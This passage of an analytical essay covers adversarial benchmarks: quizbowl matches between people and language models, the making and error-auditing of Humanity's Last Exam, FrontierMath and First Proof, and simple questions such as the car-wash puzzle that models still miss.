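which is positive only if $p$ is above 60%. A player who regularly interrupts when only half sure will lose ground, however much they know.

### The champions of 2019

In May 2019, four former champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* beat a computer 190 to 160 at quizbowl. The computer was at least as fast and accurate as the champions on plain facts, such as the melting point of an element, but it sometimes failed when a question linked cryptic clues about different subjects. One of the champions, Roger Craig, told Carroll his team would probably have won about 60% of repeat matches.

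The champions weren't facing the best system available, though Carroll places the match in the last days when people could win. They played systems that undergraduates had built as final projects for a course, according to the University of Maryland's *Four Jeopardy! champions competed against CMSC 470*. QANTA's *Competitions*, the project's history, calls these systems "not as high-powered" as the others in the series. A QANTA system had already beaten the *Jeopardy!* champion Ken Jennings in 2015. In 2018, a human team beat a stronger system 300 to 30 on questions that people had written to stump computers. The type of question and the choice of opponent therefore mattered at least as much as the year.

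### Writing against ChatGPT

By 2023, question writers had to fool large language models. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) studied how the writers fared, apparently using the same 399 questions that became AdvQA, the trivia set behind AdvScore.

The AdvQA writing interface put the label "Fooled This Machine" next to each wrong answer from its search systems and small language models. Writers were instructed to revise a question if its intended answer came up first in the search results. ChatGPT was too slow to include, so writers found out only after finishing whether they had fooled it. The researchers knew that some writers also used ChatGPT to help them write.

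ChatGPT was much harder to defeat than the systems in the interface. DPR, one of the search systems, answered 3% of the questions correctly, while ChatGPT answered 34%. But the researchers didn't report how many drafts or minutes each successful question took, so the study can't show how much more work it took to fool ChatGPT.

Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber also found that 65% of the questions fooled both DPR and ChatGPT, and they suggest that writing against a search system helps to stump a language model. This is weak evidence, because DPR missed nearly every question, so almost any question that ChatGPT missed would have counted as fooling both. A better test would compare these questions with others that the same people wrote without the aids.

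Other figures in the study conflict. The researchers give ChatGPT's accuracy as 40% in one place, but also report that 163 of the 184 competition questions fooled every machine. ChatGPT would then have answered at most 21 questions, or 11%, correctly. The researchers may not have counted ChatGPT among the machines.

Poor questions were a larger problem than questions that failed to fool a machine. More than half of the submissions were left out of the competition. In sets by trivia experts, 57% of the questions were acceptable, compared with 38% in sets by college students. The researchers rejected one question as too subjective because it asked for the film, starring Chris Pratt and Jack Black, about one of the "most popular and well-known" video game icons.

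Of the 184 surviving questions, 90 fooled every machine but not every human team. One of these asks which islands a German admiral named after an English captain, not after the librettist of *HMS Pinafore* or the announcer of *Jeopardy!*. Someone who has never heard of the captain can still work out "Gilbert Islands" from the surname the other two men share. Another 73 fooled every machine and every human team, so they give people no clear advantage even if their answers are correct.

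Some questions worked because of when a model's training data ended. Asked which actor slapped someone at an awards show while standing up for his wife, ChatGPT named Brad Pitt and invented a supporting story. When the researchers gave it a retrieved passage about the 2022 Academy Awards, it changed its answer to Will Smith. A question like this may stop working once a developer trains a model on more recent text, even if the new model reasons no better.

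### People against GPT-4 in 2024

For the next matches, described in *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) hired six writers and ten editors, who produced 243 questions with feedback from GPT-3.5. After each sentence of a question, the interface showed the model's confidence as well as its guess, and whether it would have interrupted to answer. The writers tried to keep the guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence. The instructions also encouraged clues that made the model confident in a wrong answer.

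The questions from 2018 had become much easier for models by then. GPT-4 could answer 80% of those questions after 60% of the clues. It answered only 31% of the new questions at that point, and 52% after all the clues.

Seventeen human teams played at three competitions, two in person and one online. Their opponents included GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the small model Mistral 7B. The table gives the models' wins against human teams, from QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*.

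| | MIT | Berkeley | Online | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 8 of 11 | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 20 |

These totals add up to 56 matches, but Sung, Fleisig and colleagues report 55, so the records may be slightly off. Even so, GPT-4o won more than three-quarters of its matches on questions people had written to mislead an earlier model from the same company. The best human teams were stronger than GPT-4o's record suggests. The online winners won nine of their ten matches, including three against models.

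### Knowing when to answer

The main finding of Sung, Fleisig and colleagues is that people are less accurate than models but better calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. GPT-4o's winning record seems to conflict with this, but the teams varied a lot in strength. The top quarter were both more accurate and better calibrated than the models. Weaker players knew less than GPT-4 for most of a question but were usually better at deciding when to interrupt.

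To separate knowledge from judgement, the researchers had 15 players answer 35 to 40 questions, giving an answer after each clue and saying whether they would interrupt. On most questions, players who had the right answer chose to interrupt more than half the time, compared with less than 45% for the models. The models were typically more likely than people to interrupt with a wrong answer.

On one question about paintings, GPT-4o interrupted early with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. A human team waited and correctly answered "Van Gogh self-portraits". Another question described Alice Walker's trip to a Florida town to write about Zora Neale Hurston, who had lived there. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players recognised that the question was about Walker. Models sometimes gave the wrong kind of answer entirely, suggesting "Fermat's Little Theorem" and *The Lion, the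 Witch and the Wardrobe* when the answer was Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*.

For the matches, the researchers calculated each model's confidence in advance and had it interrupt when that number passed a fixed threshold, which they had set using ordinary questions. The match questions included clues chosen to produce confident errors, so a threshold that worked well on ordinary questions would tend to be too low. This setup may have caused some of the models' reckless interruptions.

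The researchers also measured confidence without a threshold. Their score, CalScore, compares a model with the human teams at each clue $t$:

$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\Big(\text{average of } (1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t\Big)$$

Here $c_t$ is the model's confidence, $g_t$ is 1 if its guess is right and -1 if it is wrong, and $h_t$ measures the extent to which human teams have already answered correctly. The function $r$ converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1, and lower scores are better. A confident error counts most when no human team knows the answer yet, because people are then least able to notice the mistake.

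CalScore penalises a model for not knowing the answer as well as for poor calibration. A model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but before any human team has answered, its average is $0.3 \times 0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.3 = -0.12$. If $r$ simply maps the range from -1 to 1 onto 0 to 1, the model's CalScore is 0.56, where lower is better. A model that always reported zero confidence would get 0.50, which is better than GPT-4's 0.588, the lowest score of the six models tested.

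An older measure gives clearer evidence of overconfidence. It groups answers by the model's stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 22 percentage points for GPT-4o, 26 for GPT-4 and 78 for Mistral 7B. The researchers don't give the same figure for people. The gaps would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because these questions tend to produce confident errors.

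### People and AI on the same team

In June 2025, the organisers put people and computers on the same teams for two tournaments, one in person and one online. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 games with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, programs that each used one or more language models. Before a game, each team picked two agents, which could interrupt questions as the human players could. If an agent did badly, its teammates could mute it for the rest of the game.

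People were wrong in 20.0% of their interruptions and AI agents in 29.4%. In one case, an agent heard about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the agent. Muted agents could no longer interrupt, so the 29.4% covers only the agents that teams still trusted at the time, and the rate might well have been higher without muting.

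Teams muted agents up to 30% more often on music, spatial reasoning and questions that linked different fields, where the agents did worse. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* also ranks the music and spatial reasoning sets among the three hardest for AI. On a question about Clara Schumann's compositions, agents confidently named Liszt or Chopin while people often waited for more clues. Literature was a strength for the agents in 2025 but the weakest or second-weakest subject for every model in 2024, so which subjects are weak may depend partly on that year's questions and models.

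Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more on these questions by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. The same agents were valuable in the bonus rounds, where a team that had answered correctly received a three-part question and could confer. People first agreed on an answer, then saw their agents' answers and explanations, and then made a final choice. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly more than the 77.6% a team would have reached by always picking the better of its two agents' answers.

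It had also become hard to write bonus questions that gave people an advantage. People beat the agents by more than 20 percentage points on only 11% of them, while the agents beat people by that much on 45%. However, the writers weren't only trying to stump AI; they wanted questions that neither side could easily answer alone. The agents used models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which have since been superseded, so their error rates and weak subjects may not hold for current systems.

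In May 2026, Boyd-Graber told Carroll that computers were now more accurate than good quizbowl players. On one recent set of questions, his system got about 70% right and people about 55%. Carroll adds that computers are catching up on adversarial questions too, but gives no figures for those.

### Few players and changing rules

In these matches, people and models face the same questions under similar pressure, and wrong answers are penalised. Many test sets don't compare models with people this way, and accuracy scoring gives a confident error the same mark as an admission of ignorance. The players can also expose faulty questions. But the result of a match depends on who plays. In 2024, GPT-4o could beat most of its opponents, while the best human teams still outplayed the models. Four days before the in-person tournament in 2025, the organisers were still struggling to find players, according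 to a mailing-list message, *June 14 Human-AI Trivia Competition at the University of Maryland* (Boyd-Graber Ying, 2025).

The 24 games in 2025 also shared only 140 interruptible questions. One misleading clue could therefore cause errors in several games, so the results are less certain than those of 24 independent games would be. The writers were a small group who chose to take part, and in 2024 the organisers recruited them through a public quizbowl forum. Other writers might have found different weaknesses, or found the same ones less often.

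The matches don't form a consistent series either. People played against student projects in 2019 and commercial models in 2024, and alongside AI agents in 2025. The 2026 competition added images, according to TRAILS's *QANTA 2026*. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes one of its measures, how often a human captain accepted the AI's advice. A trend in the scores could reflect any of these changes as well as better models. QANTA has released every question from the 2024 matches with the point at which each team interrupted. Researchers could reduce the problem by testing a newer model against those recorded answers, provided that its developer had not trained it on the questions.

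## Expert exams built from questions that leading models get wrong

Quizbowl players can often tell when a question is faulty, because they know the subject about as well as the writer does. This check is weaker when specialists write questions for frontier models, the most capable models available at the time. A specialist writes a question in their own field, several leading models try to answer it, and it goes to human review only if they get it wrong. Most people can't answer the resulting questions or check the answer key.

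The best-known exam of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The exam covers more than 100 subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. About 14% of the questions include an image, and 24% are multiple choice.

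One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another involves two counters on neighbouring points of a network. At each step, a coin toss picks one counter, which moves to a random neighbour of the other. The question is for which class of networks every arrangement becomes equally likely in the long run. Suppose the points can be coloured black and white so that every link joins a black point to a white one. A counter that starts on black can then move only to black points, so half of the arrangements never occur. The right choice is therefore connected networks that can't be coloured this way. A student of probability could work this out, but answering the hummingbird question requires having studied the bone or read about it.

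Nobody could do well on the whole exam. This makes it very hard to estimate the gap between human and model scores, because skilled people would have to answer the same questions as the models. The organisers rely instead on the question writer's answer and the judgement of a few reviewers.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested every draft question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview as well. A question that called for a written answer could pass only if all of the models got it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, since it might have guessed.

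The *Nature* version of the organisers' paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives the number of questions at each stage.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to fool the models | more than 70,000 | |
| Questions that fooled them and went to reviewers | about 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after the first round of review | 6,000 | 46% |
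| Final public set | 2,500 | 42% |

The first figure counts attempts, so a question that a writer revised and tried again may be counted several times. The last step rejected fewer questions than the 42% figure suggests, because the organisers also kept a private set to detect models trained on the public questions.

About 19% of the attempts fooled the models, almost the same as the raw fooling rate in Adversarial NLI. The similar rates don't mean that the models of 2024 were as easy to fool as those of 2019, because the earlier writers were online workers who had a few minutes per item, while the later ones were experts who could choose the most obscure topics in their field.

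Some questions got through by luck. If each of the six models had an even chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors were unrelated, all six would miss it once in 64 attempts, so a writer who kept making small changes to a question might eventually get it through. Errors that the models share make this more likely. Four of the models used in the difficulty check later scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam, although the check had removed nearly every question they could answer at the time. The organisers attribute these scores to random variation in the models' answers and chose not to filter the questions again.

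The reviewers had graduate degrees and picked questions to review from their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, which mainly helped its writer make it precise and give it a single answer. In the second round, organisers and reviewers chose the best of the improved questions. Reviewers didn't have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. They mostly judged whether a question followed the guidelines, so a well-written question with a wrong answer could pass both rounds.

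HLE had 3,000 questions at launch, according to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*. The organisers then invited the public to report errors and looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine. They checked each of these by hand and removed the ones whose answers were easy to find online. This hardly changed leading models' scores.

### What a question costs

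The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question entered the exam could also become a co-author of the paper. The prize money works out to $200 for each of the 2,500 final questions, or about $38 for each of the 13,000 that fooled the models.

A checked item in Adversarial NLI cost about $1. An expert's time costs more than an online worker's whatever the model can do, so the difference isn't a clean measure of how much harder models have become to fool. But the $200 leaves out the cost of running the models, the reviewers' and auditors' time, and the work of writers who won nothing. Most of the final questions earned no prize, so many writers presumably took part for the credit, the interest or the chance of winning.

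HLE took about 28 logged attempts for each question in the public set, while Adversarial NLI took about 10 for each verified error. But HLE's reviewers also rejected questions for being unclear or less interesting than others, so its ratio reflects the exam's standards as well as the difficulty of fooling a model. Neither paper about HLE gives the time spent writing questions, which would be the most useful figure.

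### Scores from 2025 to 2026

At launch, models scored so low that small differences in score meant little. The table shows how the scores rose. The full-set column comes from the *Nature* paper. The text-only figures for the first four models come from Phan and colleagues. The other text-only figures come from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from late 2025 and early 2026.

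| | Full set (%) | Text-only questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 8.5 |
| o3-mini (high) | – | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | – |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 33.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 39.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 40.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on both versions, but later models may not, so the two columns shouldn't be joined into a single trend. The best text-only score tripled in about a year, from 13.4% to 40.4%. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but no score in the table is above 50%. A limited search found no results from the second half of 2026. Several generations of models have appeared since the 40.4% score, so it almost certainly understates what the best models can do now.

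The search also found no reliable scores for models with tools such as a search engine. Such scores would measure something different, because a hard question about an obscure inscription becomes easier for a model that can find the right reference book. The exam's questions and answers are also public, so the model might find the answer key.

Developers could have trained later models on the public questions too. The private set exists to detect this, but the table omits private-set scores and so can't show how much of the rise comes from exposure to the exam. Scores rose for models from many developers, which makes it less likely that one company's training data explains the rise.

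The organisers grouped six models' answers by length and found that accuracy rose steadily up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. They conclude that more reasoning isn't always better. But models tend to write more when they are stuck, so the longest answers may belong to the hardest questions, and limiting their length wouldn't necessarily raise accuracy.

The organisers also asked each model how confident it was. The typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 89 points for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-5. As with the quizbowl questions, GPT-4o's gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the organisers chose questions that it got wrong.

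Some researchers doubted from the start that a high score would mean much. Kevin Zhou, a physicist at Berkeley, pointed out that taking an exam is very different from doing research, which is much less structured. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, would rather test whether a system could do an intern's job, according to The Decoder. He noted that models can excel at complicated problems with clear rules and still fail at things people find easy. The organisers accept that success on HLE wouldn't show that a model can do research on its own. The exam measures whether a model can reach known answers to well-defined questions, provided those answers are correct.

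### Disputed answer keys

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers or shows them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

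The HLE organisers ran two audits of their own before the release. In each, students from leading American universities worked through a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student disagreed with the answer key, the student, the question's writer and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. After the first audit, the organisers looked for other questions with the same problems, such as answers that depended on rounding, and revised or removed them. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. If that figure comes from the second sample alone, its margin of sampling error is about five percentage points either way.

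They also responded to the criticism of the biology and chemistry questions. A new review of questions in biology, chemistry and health found disagreement on about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count against a question. They say this method and result are close to those of the outside critique. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed, and it supported the answer key. A careful reviewer working alone can therefore wrongly reject a sound question, which is a good reason to use several reviewers and let the question's writer reply.

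The organisers' other two arguments are weaker. They say that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, so an outside reviewer may find nothing in the literature to confirm the answer. That may be true, but then the only evidence is the contributor's word, even though the organisers describe the answers as easily verifiable. They also say that some reviewers didn't realise that certain multiple-choice questions have no perfect answer and ask only for the most plausible option. A model could make the same mistake unless the question made this clear.

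Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, which flagged cases where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. Reviewers at Alibaba then accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain.

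The 1,143 revised items and 689 uncertain ones make up nearly three-quarters of the exam, but not all of them are wrong. Many of the revisions corrected only the written solution, which doesn't affect anyone's score. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, and computer science. Engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a miscellaneous category make up about 22% of HLE, or 550 questions, so many of the uncertain items may be ones that nobody on the project felt able to judge.

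The test scores give a better estimate of how many questions had a problem that mattered. Zhai and colleagues scored models before and after the corrections, on all text-only questions and on those whose question or answer they had changed. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.78 points on the whole set and 29.94 points on the changed questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, their share of the set is

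$$\frac{7.78}{29.94} \approx 26\%.$$

The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other six models in their table, so the team changed the question or the answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only items. Some of these changes only repaired notation, so the share with a wrong answer is lower. The estimate is still well above the organisers' 15.4%, and it excludes any faults in the uncertain items.

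One of the corrected questions shows how an expert can write a wrong key that defeats every model. It concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes each word, and a target model accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right),$$

where the two $P$s are the probabilities that the models give to that word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The original key had it below 1, because a graphics chip performs the two calculations in slightly different ways and the results may not match perfectly. An engineer might well see this happen, but a model that gave the textbook answer got no credit. In another case, a chemistry question contained the wrong molecular masses and had no consistent solution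 until the reviewers corrected them.

The corrections may favour models somewhat. Models helped to identify the faulty questions and suggest repairs, so a repaired answer key may be more likely to match a model's answers. Human experts made the final decisions, but after seeing the models' answers. Alibaba also makes two of the models in the study. Claude Opus 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max have identical scores on both sets before the corrections, which could be a copying error.

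The corrections raised all seven models' scores by between 8 and 12 points but didn't change their ranking. The gaps between models shrank, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, falling from 15.5 points to 11.8. The models' stated confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, probably because the faulty answer keys had often marked it wrong when it was confident and correct.

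### Why better models leave more faulty questions

As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of the questions that appear to stump them, even in a carefully written expert exam. Suppose that specialists write 1,000 questions, that 50 have wrong answer keys, and that no model gives the wrong answer in the key. All 50 then appear to stump the models. If the models solve 60% of the other 950, they miss 380 sound questions. In total, 430 questions appear to stump the models, and about 12% of those are faulty.

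Now suppose that better models solve 90% of the sound questions. They miss only 95 of these, but all 50 faulty ones remain. The faulty share is now 50 out of 145, or about 34%. At 99%, it would be 84%. If $w$ is the share of drafts with wrong keys and $a$ is the share of sound questions that the models solve, then

$$\text{faulty share of stumpers} = \frac{w}{w + (1-w)(1-a)}.$$

This is the same effect that Shirali and colleagues describe for questions on which annotators disagree.

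Review lowers the share of faulty questions, but the share still rises as models improve. If reviewers catch 40 of the 50 faulty questions and reject none of the sound ones, the faulty share is about 3% when models solve 60% of the sound questions, 10% when they solve 90% and 51% when they solve 99%. To keep the share constant, reviewers would have to become more accurate every time the models did. They would also have to do so on harder material, because the sound questions that remain take the most expertise to check.

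Even a low rate of careless mistakes could leave many wrong answer keys in HLE. The models got about 81% of the 70,000 attempts right, and 13,000 questions went to reviewers. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those reached reviewers, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%. This figure is rough because some attempts were at the same question, but it is close to the rate of disagreement that the organisers found in the finished exam.

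The corrected scores also fit this explanation. Grok 4.1, the weakest model that Zhai and colleagues tested, scored 43% on the changed questions after correction but, judging by its overall score, only about 24% on the rest. Many of the changed questions had probably entered HLE because models gave the right answer and the key was wrong, so they were never especially hard. Some of the difference could also come from the use of models in the repairs, or from wrong keys among the uncertain questions. Gemini 3 Pro shows almost no difference, with 49% on the changed questions and 48% on the rest.

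The same effect appears when researchers study models' errors on a finished exam. Suppose that 15.4% of the 2,500 answers in the key are wrong and that no model gives any of those wrong answers. Then 385 questions are faulty and the highest possible score is about 85%. A model that scores 40% misses 1,500 questions, about a quarter of them faulty, while a model that scores 80% misses 500, more than three-quarters of them faulty. Most of the second model's recorded errors would therefore be mistakes in the exam and wouldn't show what the model can't do. The real figures may be lower, because a disputed answer isn't always wrong.

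The organisers expect models to reach this ceiling. They plan a version called HLE-Rolling, which they will update with corrections and new questions, so that researchers can switch to it when scores on the original stop being informative. But new questions written to stump stronger models will start with a higher share of wrong answer keys unless the checks improve too.

One way to improve these exams is to have experts examine individual errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of this kind, covering HLE's physics questions and five other physics tests. An auditor who works in the relevant subfield first checks whether the question is well posed and the answer key is correct. If either is faulty, the case counts as a benchmark error. Otherwise the auditor decides whether the model's answer is wrong or the grading program failed to recognise a correct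 answer, perhaps because the answer used a different convention or an equivalent formula. The researchers dropped the faulty questions from four of the tests, including HLE's, and repaired what they could in the other two, for instance by adding a missing boundary condition. The paper's title includes the phrase "near-saturation of leading benchmarks", so they evidently attribute much of the models' apparent weakness to the tests.

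HLE uses another language model, o3-mini, to check answers against the key, so grading errors matter. If o3-mini rejects a correct answer written in an unfamiliar form, that answer is marked wrong, just as it would be if the key were wrong. Statistical measures such as AdvScore can't easily separate these two cases, because they need many skilled people to answer each question, and only a handful of people in the world may be able to answer an HLE question.

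### Mathematics runs out of known answers

Mathematics should have fewer disputed answer keys, since a correct proof establishes the answer. It is also the subject in which question writers first ran short of problems that models couldn't solve. Reasoning models were already stronger in mathematics than in other subjects in early 2025, when o3-mini got 18.6% of HLE's text-only mathematics questions right but only 13.4% of the whole exam.

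Later that year, mathematicians met to write the hardest problems they could for Tier 4, the top level of FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

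The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) contains 43 problems, and the update that produced it dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These corrections could have raised the scores considerably, but they can't explain most of the change. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty and the first models had solved every one of them, the starting score would have been 47% instead of 5%. The corrections also show that answer keys can be wrong even in precise subjects. A specialist who spends weeks solving a problem has many chances to make a mistake, and few other people will redo the work.

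Once models solve nearly every problem whose answer is known, writers can turn to problems that nobody has solved, as FrontierMath Erdős does. Its name recalls Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of open problems. Such a test has no answer key that could be wrong, and models can't have seen a solution in training. But it doesn't fit the definition of adversarial data collection, which requires questions that people can answer. Every mathematician who tried these problems has also failed to solve them, so a model's failure doesn't reveal a weakness that people lack.

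First Proof, a project by a team of mathematicians, stays closer to everyday research. The organisers wanted problems that matter to working mathematicians, not ones that make a company's product look good. A pilot round in February 2026 had mixed results, and the companies' internal systems did far better than the models they sold to the public. Outsiders had difficulty knowing what those systems were or how the companies had used them, so for the second round the organisers accepted only publicly available models and set stricter rules. OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to take part.

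*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system solved six or seven of the ten problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The scores are ranges because the graders accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, as a journal might, and some proofs were borderline.

The winner, IMProofBench, came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University and used the same ChatGPT model at its core. When that model got stuck, it could consult others, including Claude and Gemini. The extra problems it solved therefore came from how the researchers combined existing models, though with only ten problems, a difference of about two could also be luck. The result still makes it harder to claim that a problem stumps current AI, because a model that fails on its own may succeed when a few others check its work. The winner solved six or seven problems, and all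 four entrants together also solved six or seven, so the other three added at most one.

In one case, the AI succeeded with a method that the problem's writers had thought of but found too tedious to carry out. According to Howlett, the systems are especially good at finding obscure references and trying familiar techniques repeatedly. A question made hard by rare reading or long calculation therefore tests what the models do well.

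First Proof also moved much of the expense from writing questions to marking answers. An HLE answer is short enough for a program to check against a key, but a proof may look convincing for pages before it goes wrong. The systems also produced a lot of worthless text with their successes. The organisers paid expert graders and brought them to Harvard for two days of intensive work. Reviewing an ordinary mathematical proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, called grading AI solutions "a painful, thankless task".

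## Easy questions that leading models still sometimes miss

Easy questions avoid most of these costs, because almost anyone can write one and check the answer. When a company releases a new model, people share its silliest mistakes on social media. Kelly and colleagues collected popular posts like these and found mistakes in five areas: logic, visual perception, simple arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions that rest on a false premise. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) gives an arithmetic example, the claim that 2.11 is greater than 2.9, but doesn't name a model that made it.

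A single post can't show whether a model makes the mistake every time or made it once in 50 tries. Several researchers have measured how often models get one popular question wrong.

### The car-wash question

Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking. Jo then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions, which differed only in the text that came with the question.

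| Text added to the question | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role for the model | 0 |
| Facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 6 |
| Instructions to work through the situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| Those instructions and the facts | 19 |
| Everything together | 20 |

The instructions helped more than the facts, probably because they made the model state the goal before recommending anything. The last three rows differ by at most three answers, which could be chance.

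The instructions worked much less well as part of a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the question right 100 times out of 100 when it received only those instructions. When they were part of a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products, it got 0 out of 20 with one such prompt and 6 out of 20 with another. With the second prompt, seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of them recommended driving. The other four right answers didn't mention it. A program scored the replies by looking for set phrases, so it may have misread a few.

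*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines what drives the mistake. The researchers made seven open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, give a final answer immediately. They then compared the probabilities of the two answers:

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A score of zero means that walking and driving are equally likely. Six of the models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, with average scores between 2.2 (walking is nine times as likely as driving) and 13.8 (about a million times as likely). The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which favoured driving by about 11 to 1. Larger models weren't consistently better.

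When the researchers hid or contradicted the distance, every model moved towards driving. When they changed the goal that makes the car necessary, the effects were smaller and went in both directions. The models' preference also changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. The models were mostly responding to the distance. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this "salience bias", the tendency to follow an obvious number and overlook an unstated requirement. But the scores describe a model's immediate answer, and a model that reasons first may answer differently.

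*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, from July 2026, prints wrong answers from Gemini and DeepSeek to a version of the question in which the car wash is 50 metres away. One reply includes a comment that the question is trickier than it sounds, then recommends walking. It's unclear whether the leading models of autumn 2026 still make this mistake. If they don't, that may be because their developers trained them on this famous question, so a fair test would need new questions that work the same way.

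### How Humanity's First Exam chose its questions

Kelly and colleagues took this approach for Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's benchmark of simple questions. They first assembled 500 trial prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. Many of these tested several skills at once, so the researchers divided the material into 23 narrower skills and wrote new questions for each. Each new question, called a seed, had to meet three criteria:

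- **Simplicity.** The task and the mistake are easy to explain.
- **Relatability.** People can solve it with common sense or by looking, without special knowledge.
- **Shock value.** A wrong answer from a frontier model would seem absurd, given what else the model can do.

Each seed also had to get at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts, four each by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. That error could come from Flash-Lite, a small and fast model. The shock-value criterion concerns how a frontier model's failure would look, so a seed could pass even if no frontier model had missed it.

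Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, accepted a written-answer question only if every model missed it. The table compares the two rules for a question given to five equally good models, assuming their errors are unrelated.

| Chance of a right answer on one try | Chance of entry if one error in 20 tries is enough | Chance of entry if all five models must miss it on one try |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 1 in 10 billion |
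| 97% | 46% | 1 in 41 million |
| 80% | 99% | 1 in 3,125 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 1 in 32 |

Under the weaker rule, a question that models nearly always answer correctly has a fair chance of getting into the exam. Kelly and colleagues could therefore fill an exam without finding a single easy question that stumped every model. They wanted to study unreliable answers, and requiring every model to fail would have excluded most of the questions they were interested in, so their use of the weaker rule doesn't prove that easy questions that stump every model had run out.

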